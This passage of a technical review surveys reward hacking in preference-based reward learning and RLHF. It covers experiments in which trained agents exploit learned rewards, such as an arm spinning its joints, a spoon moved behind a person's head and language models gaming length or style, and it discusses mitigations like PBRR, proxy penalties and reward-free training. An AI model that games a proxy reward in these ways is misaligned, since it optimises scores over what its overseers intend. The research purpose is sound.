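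To get a reusable reward, one could also collect comparisons of the new agents' behaviour. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did roughly this with small language models, using a larger model as the simulated teacher. In each of four rounds, they trained a policy on a fixed reward model, collected comparisons of the policy's output, and fitted a new reward model. The policies exploited the reward model less from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

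Two of their choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round's. This fits the suspicion that one-sided clips spoil a reward. Starting every round from the original policy was also more reliable than continuing with the previous round's policy, because a policy that had already exploited its reward model was hard to correct. Each restart in effect tests whether the reward model can train a new policy, and any failures are used in the next round's comparisons.

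*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which also deals with language models, automates part of the correction. Its method, Dynalize, looks for exploits while the policy trains and adds penalties for them, but keeps the reward model as the main measure of quality.

Retraining tests are still uncommon in simulated control. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports one for a method that uses comparisons to correct a hand-written reward. Citing McKinney and colleagues, the researchers trained new policies on their finished rewards in simulations of highway traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and all three rewards led to nearly optimal policies. When they kept training for longer than they had while learning the corrections, the pandemic policy improved further,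 but the insulin policy got worse with substantially more training.

They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policy used to learn the reward. That is easy to do with the same algorithm. But one reason for wanting a reusable reward is to train with a more powerful algorithm, which may get much further in the same number of steps and reach the reward's errors sooner.

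## Reaching, feeding and scratching: accurate reward models that train bad policies

When a new agent trained on a finished reward model does badly, the comparisons may be to blame, because they show only what an earlier agent did. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models under much better conditions in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They collected up to 52,326 comparisons in advance, had a program answer all of them correctly, and included everything the true reward depends on in the model's inputs. The models predicted 93% to 98% of the answers to new comparisons of the same kind, but most of the policies trained on them failed.

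### Three tasks with nothing hidden

All three tasks use simulated robots. In reaching, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. In feeding, a robot arm must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in scratching, it must scratch an itchy spot on a person's arm.

To get trajectories of varying quality, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and then replaced a share of its actions with random ones, using six levels from none to 100%. They collected 324 trajectories, which form 52,326 pairs, and the program compared every pair by true reward. The researchers trained a small neural network on these comparisons, froze it, and used it as the reward to train a new policy for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward for the same number of steps. The success rates are averages over three runs.

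| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. In the scratching task, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

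Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with all 52,326. In the other two tasks, success never exceeded 10%.

A policy can also fail because the training algorithm didn't find the behaviour the reward favours. To check for this, Tien and colleagues scored both policies with both rewards.

| Task | Learned reward: policy trained on it | Learned reward: policy trained on the true reward | True reward: policy trained on the learned reward | True reward: policy trained on it |
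|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 45 | 3 | −43 | −6 |
| Feeding | 277 | 124 | −27 | 129 |
| Scratching | 17 | 10 | −47 | 248 |

In each task, the bad policy has a higher learned reward than the good one, so the problem is the learned reward rather than a failure to optimize it.

Half-cheetah gave the opposite result. With all the comparisons, the learned reward was 816 for the good policy and 191 for the policy trained on that reward, so longer or better training might have fixed the problem. The researchers attribute this exception to the true reward being simple. With only 780 comparisons, however, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy here too.

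### What 97% accuracy leaves open

The 52,326 comparisons contain less information than their number suggests, because they all follow from a single ranking of 324 trajectories, which holds about 2,240 bits. Those trajectories and the 60 in the test all come from one expert with varying amounts of randomness.

This makes high accuracy easy to reach. Suppose the six levels of randomness are equally common in the test and more randomness always means less reward. A model that detects only the level of randomness then correctly ranks every pair from different levels and half of the pairs from the same level. Its accuracy is about 92%, nearly the same as the scratching model's, although it has learned nothing about scratching.

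The feeding error shows how a reward can fit the data and still be wrong. One term of the true reward is the negative of the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The network instead learned something close to the signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it.

| Position of the spoon | Correct reward (minus the distance) | Learned reward (minus the signed distance) |
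|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 25 cm past it, behind the head | −25 | +25 |

If the spoon stays in front of the mouth in every trajectory, the two formulas give each trajectory the same total. They then predict the same probabilities for each answer and have the same loss, so no number of such comparisons can show which is correct. But under the learned formula, a robot earns 2,500 points for holding the spoon behind the head for 100 steps and 0 for holding it at the mouth. In the actual data, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The 60% success rate may mean that the spoon often delivered some food as it passed the mouth.

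Joint speed has no effect on the reaching arm's true reward, but good trajectories in the data had slightly faster joints, so the network learned a small reward for speed. Suppose this reward is 0.01 points per unit of speed. At an ordinary speed of 5, it adds 0.05 points per step, which rarely changes the outcome of a comparison. At a speed of 200, it adds 2 points per step, and spinning scores higher than reaching. The model had correctly learned that a folded arm is worse than one that reaches the target, but the training data contained no folded arm spinning that fast.

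### Changing one condition at a time

Tien and colleagues use the term "distractors" for inputs like joint speed. When they removed all the distractors from the reaching task, the policy improved drastically, and the more they left in, the worse it did. Removing distractors also helped in the scratching task, but not in the feeding task, where the network had misused the distance to the mouth, an input that the true reward does depend on.

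Larger reward networks gave mixed results. With the full set of comparisons, feeding performance rose steadily with network size, while reaching performance rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. Measured by EPIC distance, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the behaviour in the comparisons (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.707 against 0.598).

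Wrong answers had a similar effect. The researchers simulated four of B-Pref's kinds of imperfect teacher. The reward models still predicted new answers well, but the policies trained on them became much worse. The teacher with Bradley–Terry errors got fewer than 3% of comparisons wrong, but collecting more comparisons from it still seemed to hurt the policy. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. Random errors may average out over the behaviour in the comparisons, but that does not protect a policy that starts to behave in ways the comparisons did not cover.

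In another test, Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food from the reward model. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4% of attempts. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%, also without information about the food, so a policy can do without information that the reward model needs. When the food information was included, the learned reward led to 97% success. The rate in the main experiment was only 60%, probably because the network was smaller. If so, the comparisons contained enough information to learn feeding, but the smaller network failed to use it.

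Policies still failed at scratching even with more data, larger networks, no distractors and perfect answers. The true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to compute this. The researchers suspect that it learned simple cues that hold throughout a trajectory instead of a rule that combines several measurements. Performance improved greatly when they added an input that indicates whether a scratch has just happened. But someone has to program that input, which amounts to writing part of the reward by hand.

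### When a reward is hackable

These failures raise the question of how close a learned reward must be to the true one before it is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward an agent trains on a proxy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

proxy reward of π′ > proxy reward of π

true reward of π′ < true reward of π

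An agent that switches from π to π′ then makes progress by the proxy while doing worse in fact.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (2 points). Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. A plan that scores higher on this proxy then leads by at least 1 point, and counting the kitchen can at most cancel that lead.

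The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy reward is 1 for the first policy and 0.9 for the second, but the true rewards are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If an agent may use any policy, including random ones, the only proxies that aren't hackable are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that are the same for every policy. (If the true reward itself is constant, there is nothing to lose.)

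The proof works by mixing two policies. If a proxy isn't hackable and neither reward is constant, then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. We can rescale the rewards so that these policies get 10 and 0. Suppose a third policy then has a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 4. An agent that tosses a coin before each attempt to choose between the best and worst policies gets 5 on average under both rewards. Switching from the third policy to the coin toss raises the proxy from 4 to 5 but lowers the true reward from 6 to 5, so the proxy is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. To avoid this contradiction, each policy's two rescaled rewards must be equal, so the true reward and the proxy rank all policies the same way.

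The coin-tossing agent has to remember how its coin landed. The proof for policies that consider only the current state is longer and uses the fact that the expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Both proofs assume finitely many states and actions. The result still holds if we consider only policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward, but we can avoid it by considering only a finite number of policies, which is why the attic-and-bedroom proxy worked at first.

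Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies it misranks, and it ignores how much true reward the agent loses. Still, hardly any reward model will rank every possible policy correctly, so they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before anyone relies on it.

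*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition ignores harmless misrankings, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on which base policy one chooses.

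### How a small error becomes a large loss

Knowing that a reward is hackable isn't enough to work out how much an agent can lose by maximising it. This loss is the policy's regret, the difference between the best policy's true reward and its own. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that regret can stay high however many comparisons the reward model learns from.

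Their example has four actions, and the reward model has to learn two numbers, p and q, whose true values are −1 and 0.1.

| Action | Formula | True reward | Learned reward if p = 1 and q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p + q | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | p | −1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | q | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B. They measure q, the difference between the two, but not p. The remaining comparison is between B and C. C is better by 1 point, but a person who makes Bradley–Terry errors picks B 27% of the time. When the person picks B, the best fit to the answers has a positive p, and the agent loses at least 1 point by picking A or B instead of D. More comparisons of A and B can't correct p, so the average regret stays above 0.1 for any number of comparisons.

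Testing the model on new comparisons from the same source would not reveal the problem, because nearly all of them are between A and B, and the model predicts those as well as possible.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that a pessimistic agent avoids this trap. It reduces each action's learned reward by a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of that reward. The rewards of A and B depend on p, for which there is only one answer, so their penalties are large. The reward of D depends only on q, which the many comparisons of A and B determine precisely. The agent therefore picks D once there is enough data, and its regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

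The guarantee requires comparisons that determine the value of the best policy, though they need not include that policy, as D shows. It also assumes that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The exact method may be impossible to carry out when the reward model is a neural network. A common substitute is to keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data.

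How far a policy can safely move from the data is the subject of a bound by Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They developed it for language models, but the argument is general:

error in the policy's value ≤ C × √(average squared error of the reward model on its training data)

C = √(average over the training data of ratio²)

The ratio is how often the new policy produces a piece of behaviour divided by how often that behaviour occurs in the training data. The average error under the new policy equals the average of ratio × error over the training data. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this average of products gives the bound.

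Suppose a reward model is exact on 99% of its training data and overestimates the reward by 0.5 on the other 1%. The square root of its average squared error is √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05, so it looks very accurate. A policy that stays entirely within the overrated 1% has a ratio of 100 there and 0 elsewhere, so C = √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. The bound allows an error of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is exactly this policy's error.

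If the policy does something that never occurs in the training data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens, for example, if the policy moves a spoon behind a person's head and no trajectory in the data shows that movement. The bound also depends on how far the reward model's rewards are from the true rewards, which researchers usually can't calculate from people's answers.

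Better algorithms can't fully remove the problem. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case limit on every method that learns only from comparisons collected in advance. The limit depends on how well those comparisons cover the behaviour that matters. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for a given level of coverage, no learner can avoid the worst-case regret caused by limited data and by true rewards that the model can't represent exactly.

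### Fresh comparisons and better questions

In theory, collecting comparisons of more varied behaviour should help. In the feeding task, trajectories in which the spoon passes the mouth would distinguish the correct formula from the wrong one. But somebody has to think of the mistake before they can collect such trajectories on purpose. Tien and colleagues tried taking trajectories from different stages of an agent's training instead of adding random actions to an expert's, but the resulting policies in the reaching task were no better.

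If people keep answering while the agent trains, its behaviour can reveal the mistake, but a version of this did not fix the policy in another test by Tien and colleagues. After training a policy on the learned reward, they took ten of its trajectories, had the program compare them with one another and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 such rounds, the reward model still predicted answers well and the policy still did badly.

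This conflicts with the Atari experiments, where persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen models. The results may differ because the policy had already learned to exploit its reward before the first new comparison, which made it hard to correct, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Tien and colleagues describe their test as preliminary, so it is weak evidence against fresh comparisons, but it does show that they can fail.

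Another approach is to choose more informative questions from the data that already exists. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid worlds with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Still water is a sign of success in trajectories where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, but an agent rewarded for still water can get that reward by stopping anywhere.

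Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of trajectories. It picks the new trajectory whose place in the list would reveal the most about the reward, finds that place with a few comparisons, and then infers how the trajectory compares with all the others. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. In two tasks it made almost no difference. With only five runs per task, the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Choosing single pairs by information gain or volume removal often did no better than choosing without either criterion. IMPEC may also be sensitive to wrong answers, since one can misplace a trajectory and produce many false comparisons. Because it selects from recorded trajectories, it can't be used to compare behaviour that none of them contains.

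### Penalties and stated reasons

If new comparisons aren't available, one can try to keep the agent's behaviour close to that in the old ones. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the behaviour in the comparisons, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the agent strayed. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The policies got even worse, apparently because the agent found behaviour that the classifier wrongly accepted. Pessimism has a guarantee when the agent's uncertainty is calculated correctly, but the agent can also exploit a learned measure of uncertainty.

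People can also say why they prefer a trajectory. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube was always red, so a reward model could predict every answer from colour alone. When the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of a model that learned from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, far worse than guessing.

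Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the reward model's internal representation. It splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the model to explain the person's choice by the first part. The model was 71% accurate with swapped colours after learning two tasks with reasons, and 96% accurate after four.

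Some of this improvement came from more varied data. The larger cube was blue in two of the four tasks, and learning all four together raised accuracy to 53% even without reasons. Adding more comparisons of the same kind helped much less. In a version without images, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely improved the methods that lacked ReCouPLe's split, but ReCouPLe kept improving. ReCouPLe also worked fairly well when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

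A program wrote all of these reasons, and they were always true. Hwang and colleagues note that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. Reasons also help correct some errors more than others. "The joints' speed doesn't matter" would have helped the reaching arm, but "the spoon is closer to the mouth" doesn't distinguish distance from signed distance as long as the spoon stays in front of the mouth.

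### The same gap in language models

Language models can exploit a learned reward in the same way. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, and a reward model fitted to people's comparisons scores it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives length and style as examples of features that can raise the score without making the answer better. As training continues, the learned reward often keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls, a pattern called over-optimisation. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training methods by their peak scores on a separate reward that stood in for true quality. Two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, peaked at 1.20 and 1.27. A pessimistic method that judges each policy by the worst plausible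 reward reached only 0.79, so too much caution can do more harm than over-optimisation. Their own method, which minimises the worst plausible regret, reached 1.43. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to scoring quality with a single number, because training can raise that number by improving whichever aspect affects it most and neglecting the rest. They scored answers along three learned dimensions and shifted weight away from any dimension that began to dominate. On a standard set of prompts, with an adjustment for length, their model's answers beat those of a reference model 56.5% of the time, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model. The judge was another language model, so this result also relies on a stand-in for what people want.

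## Preference-Based Reward Repair: correcting a hand-written reward with comparisons

An engineer writing a reward for the reaching arm would probably not have rewarded joint speed, as the learned model did, though the hand-written reward might have had some other flaw. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the hand-written reward and uses comparisons only to correct it. A reward that leads to terrible behaviour may be wrong about only a few kinds of step, so a small correction can be enough.

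### Closing one loophole

Besides the written formula, PBRR needs a reference policy. This can be any existing way of doing the task, such as a policy that imitates a few human drivers. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the written formula.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and have a teacher compare trajectories in pairs, one from each policy.
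3. Fit a correction to all the answers so far and add it to the written formula.

If the hand-written reward has a loophole, the trained policy will probably exploit it and the reference policy probably won't, so the comparisons pair the exploit with ordinary behaviour.

The correction is a neural network that outputs a number for each step. Write g(A) for the sum of these numbers over trajectory A. Training minimises

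loss = cross-entropy loss of (written reward + g)

+ λ × average of g(A)² + g(B)² over the pairs that the written formula ranks correctly

+ λ × average of g(preferred trajectory)² over the pairs that it ranks wrongly

where λ is 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so both penalties fade as that number grows. The first penalty discourages changes where the formula already agrees with the teacher. The second applies where they disagree. Training could fix such a pair by raising the reward of the better trajectory or by lowering that of the worse one. Only raising it costs anything, so training mostly lowers rewards that were too high.

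Suppose a boat can circle the lagoon, finish the race slowly or finish it quickly, and the reference policy finishes slowly. The hand-written reward is 5 points higher for circling than for the slow finish. The teacher prefers the slow finish, and training stops once its reward is 1 point higher than circling's. The standard loss alone changes both rewards by the same amount, raising the slow finish by 3 points and lowering circling by 3. PBRR lowers circling by 6 and leaves the slow finish unchanged.

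| Behaviour | True reward | Written reward | Corrected with the standard loss | Corrected with PBRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle the lagoon | 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Finish slowly | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Finish quickly | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With the standard loss, the slow finish now has the highest reward and the agent learns to copy the reference policy, whereas with PBRR the quick finish has the highest reward, although the teacher has never seen it. Random comparisons would take longer to reach this result. Among 100 possible behaviours, a random pair includes the overrated one 2% of the time, so finding it takes 50 comparisons on average.

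Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar example to show that PBRR can also stop too early. Suppose there is also a shortcut worth 12 points, but the formula gives it only 6. In the next round the teacher compares the quick finish with the slow one. The formula already ranks them correctly, so PBRR changes nothing, and the boat never tries the shortcut.

### Four tasks and a synthetic teacher

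Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues used, and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the insulin task, the true reward is the patient's health and the flawed one is the cost of treatment, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version.

| Task | What the flawed reward leads to | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
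| Highway traffic | Cars block the ramp | Imitates a simple model of human driving | 361 |
| Pandemic | Strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Cheap treatment and poor health | Imitates a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Tomatoes | The robot stands in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered | Waters only a few tomatoes | 361 |

A synthetic teacher, rather than people, compared whole trajectories (thirds of them in the insulin task) by their true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. The researchers say collecting so many answers from human experts would have cost too much. The 6,241 comparisons in a pandemic round involve only 158 trajectories, 79 from each policy, but each trajectory is a complete simulated lockdown strategy, which is much harder to judge than a two-second clip.

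The experiments compared PBRR with a method that learns a reward from scratch, using five networks and requesting comparisons for the pairs of trajectories on which the networks disagreed. To make the test fair, this method also received trajectories from the reference policy. Another alternative, residual reward modelling, also corrects the hand-written reward, but it uses the standard loss and comparisons among the agent's own trajectories.

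After two rounds of answers, PBRR earned substantially more true reward than every alternative in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic, learning from scratch did equally well. These first results were averages over three runs, so the researchers added six more runs. PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round in every task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR once the answers had begun. PBRR also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

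The tomato task shows how the alternatives went wrong. The true reward counts a tomato only the first time the robot visits it. In the comparisons, however, trajectories that visited more tomato squares always won, so the reward model trained from scratch learned to reward every step on a tomato square. After about 1,800 comparisons, the robot stayed on a single tomato square, much as the boat kept hitting the same targets. With residual reward modelling, the robot headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The teacher only compared such trips with one another, so the correction rewarded those three tomatoes and the robot never explored the top half of the grid. Residual reward modelling had worked well on robot arms in earlier research, probably because the written rewards there already led the agent towards the goal.

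PBRR needs both its choice of pairs and its loss. When the researchers replaced its loss with the standard one, training became less stable and the policies earned less reward, because the correction overvalued whatever the reference policy did. The loss assumes that a written formula errs mainly by rating things too high. PBRR still outperformed the other methods when the formula rated good behaviour too low, although it then needed more comparisons in the tomato task.

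The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward, which no designer would have. They did the same for the methods that learn from scratch, so this doesn't obviously favour PBRR, but all the methods might do worse in practice.

### A poor reference policy and a weak guarantee

Replacing the reference policy with a network of random weights left the results largely unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policy matters because of the situations it shows the teacher, not how well it performs. The hand-written reward matters more. When they replaced it with a random network in the tomato task, PBRR never came close to the best policy. Performance also fell when they doubled the noise in the teacher's answers, which means that a comparison the teacher would have gotten right 90% of the time is right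 only 75% of the time.

They also prove that if a round of corrections leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. By then the teacher has compared the two policies' trajectories. The trained policy is the best one under the repaired reward, so its trajectories score at least as high as the reference policy's under that reward. The repaired reward is consistent with all the teacher's answers, so the teacher must also have ranked the trained policy's trajectories at least as high.

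The proof assumes a teacher who never errs and judges by regret, comparisons that cover every trajectory either policy can produce, a correction that fits all the teacher's answers, and training that finds the best policy. The experiments did not meet these conditions, since the teacher made random errors and judged by summed reward. Even when the conditions hold, the policy may miss the shortcut in the boat example. With a random reference policy, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do at least as well as random behaviour.

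A second theorem bounds the total reward lost over T rounds by a version of PBRR that explores deliberately. The bound grows with √T and holds if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The main experiments used the simpler version because the calculations for deliberate exploration are intractable with neural networks.

PBRR could make a good hand-written reward worse if evaluators have a misleading view of the scene. Suppose a reward for grasping uses contact sensors and correctly gives nothing for a hand held in front of the object. If evaluators prefer this fake grasp to a real attempt that failed, PBRR treats their preference as evidence of an error in the reward and lowers the reward for the real attempt.

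### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

A reference policy can also restrain the agent directly. The method in *Correlated Proxies* leaves the flawed reward as it is and penalises the agent for departing from a base policy. Average speed, for example, is a sensible reward for traffic as long as cars drive the way people do. The paper proves that

true gain ≥ (gain in the flawed reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

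Each gain is the improvement in one of the rewards over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards on the base policy's behaviour. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It equals C² − 1, with C as in Tang and colleagues' bound, so it is zero if the policies behave identically.

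Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the flawed reward by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy has to move further from the base policy to get the same gain in the flawed reward, so that χ² is 4, the bound falls to (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, and the new policy may be worse than the base policy.

The usual penalty for language models compares only the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. That is enough for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but small changes in actions can add up over a long task. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can drive the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* therefore also compares the situations the policies reach.

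The table shows the median true reward over five runs (in thousands for traffic and insulin).

| Task | Base policy | Flawed reward, no penalty | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
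| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The fuller penalty prevented disaster in every task. In traffic and insulin it also closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic it closed only 11%. These figures use the best penalty strength for each task, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. The formula for the strength depends on r, which a designer would have to estimate.

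All four tasks use hand-written rewards. In a fifth test, which used a language model and a learned reward, a χ² penalty gave a score of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the usual penalty and 16.37 for the base policy. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward in this test, so the results provide little evidence about what people want.

The method estimates χ² by training a classifier to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Tien and colleagues' reaching arm had fooled a similar classifier, so how well this penalty works may depend on the task and on whether the classifier stays accurate as the policy changes.

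Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that PBRR did better than this kind of penalty, though PBRR used thousands of comparisons and the penalty needed none. A penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking can keep the agent close to a poor policy, whereas PBRR uses that policy only as a point of comparison. The penalty makes more sense when a decent policy already exists and nobody is available to make comparisons.

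### Discounting uncertain rewards

Penalising all unfamiliar behaviour also deters the agent from harmless novelty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, instead lowers the score of an action when estimates of its worth disagree:

score = estimated value / (1 + λ × (0.5 × model spread + 0.5 × annotator spread))

The model spread is the standard deviation of five separately trained value estimates, and the annotator spread is the standard deviation of several people's numerical ratings of the step. Suppose λ is 5 and a trap has an estimated value of 8, a model spread of 1 and an annotator spread of 3. Its score is 8/11, or about 0.73. An ordinary action with a value of 3 and both spreads equal to 0.2 scores 3/2, or 1.5, so the agent prefers the ordinary action. RUNE instead adds a bonus for disagreement, which makes sense while a teacher can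 still correct what the agent finds.

The formula doesn't work for negative values. An uncertain action valued at −8 scores −0.73 after division by 11, while a well-understood action valued at −3 scores −1.5. The agent would choose the first action, which is probably much worse, because its greater uncertainty brings its score closer to zero. Singha's proofs that the discount behaves sensibly assume a value of zero or more.

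In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, Singha counted 274 trap visits by the agent in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for DQN. But the agent also has to reach the goal. In a smaller grid, it almost never visited the trap, yet its true return was −4.0, even though reaching the goal was worth 10. An ordinary learner's return was −19.8.

The simulated annotators gave numerical ratings, so this was not a test of learning from comparisons. They also made the traps unusually easy to detect. Singha programmed one annotator to give stable ratings, another to find the traps mildly attractive and a third to rate them erratically, so their disagreement marked the places the agent should avoid. Without that disagreement, the spread among value estimates alone still cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, so part of the benefit did not depend on the annotators. But if all annotators are misled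 by a camera angle in the same way, their ratings will not differ, and if the value estimates also agree, the trap keeps its full score.

On the two-legged Walker, the discounted agent's return stayed near 110, while standard algorithms reached about 350. Singha attributes the higher return to exploiting the simulator, because a separate policy with a penalty on jerky joint movements had scored 108. This is weak evidence, since an agent that had merely learned less would also have a lower return.

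### Learning without a reward model

In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) blame reward hacking on reliance on learned reward models and call training directly on people's comparisons more robust, but their own algorithm still learns a reward. Like the driving experiments, it keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, here combined with one over how the environment responds to actions. In each round it draws two candidates at random, works out the best policy for each, and asks a rater to compare one trajectory from each policy. If a candidate reward has a loophole, its policy is likely to exploit it in the trajectory the rater sees, and the rater can then prefer the other one. This protection comes from continued feedback, which a method with an ordinary reward model can also use.

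*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) removes the reward model. The method takes clips from the current policy and asks many times which clip in each pair is better. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the difference in reward between the two clips from the share of answers favouring each one. Training then makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely and those in the other clip less likely. Larger differences produce larger changes, but the method limits how far the policy can move. After a few updates, it discards the answers and asks about new clips.

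An agent trained this way has no stored reward to exploit. No outdated reward model can steer the boat to the lagoon by overrating it, or keep rewarding the policy as it drifts away from the behaviour people judged. If the boat tries the lagoon by chance, the next clips show it, so people judge what the boat actually did. This removes the failure in which a reward model is right about the clips people saw and wrong about everything else. It also leaves no reward for training another agent later.

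The method needs a very large number of answers. With 1,000-step trajectories and 20-step clips, the robot experiments used 2,250 pairs per update. At 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, the total is more than 11 million answers, and a program supplied all of them. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get. They suggest training a model to predict people's preferences, but concede that this model could have the same problems as a reward model.

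The experiments did not test whether SP3O prevents reward hacking. In three simulated robot tasks, they compared it with three other methods that also lack a reward model. With the longest trajectories, SP3O did best in each task for at least one clip length. In another test, a language model learned to write less toxic text. The comparisons came from a trained toxicity classifier, which a policy can exploit just as it can exploit a reward model.

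Wrong answers do at least as much harm without a reward model. Evaluators fooled by the fake grasp will still prefer it, and each update will make it more likely. SP3O may reduce one problem with short clips, because it assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus what the current policy would probably earn afterwards. Someone could then favour a boat heading for the finish even if nothing happens within the clip. But in the experiments, the program comparing clips had access to the rest of the trajectory and used its actual rewards. A person would have to guess those rewards, and someone who overvalues hitting the ball in Pong would pass that error on to the agent.

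Agnihotri and colleagues describe a rater's competence with two numbers, one for how consistently the rater picks the trajectory they consider better and one for how close their idea of the reward is to the true one. In simulations, the algorithm did better as either number rose. The theoretical bound on the reward lost also shrinks as the rater's competence approaches an expert's.
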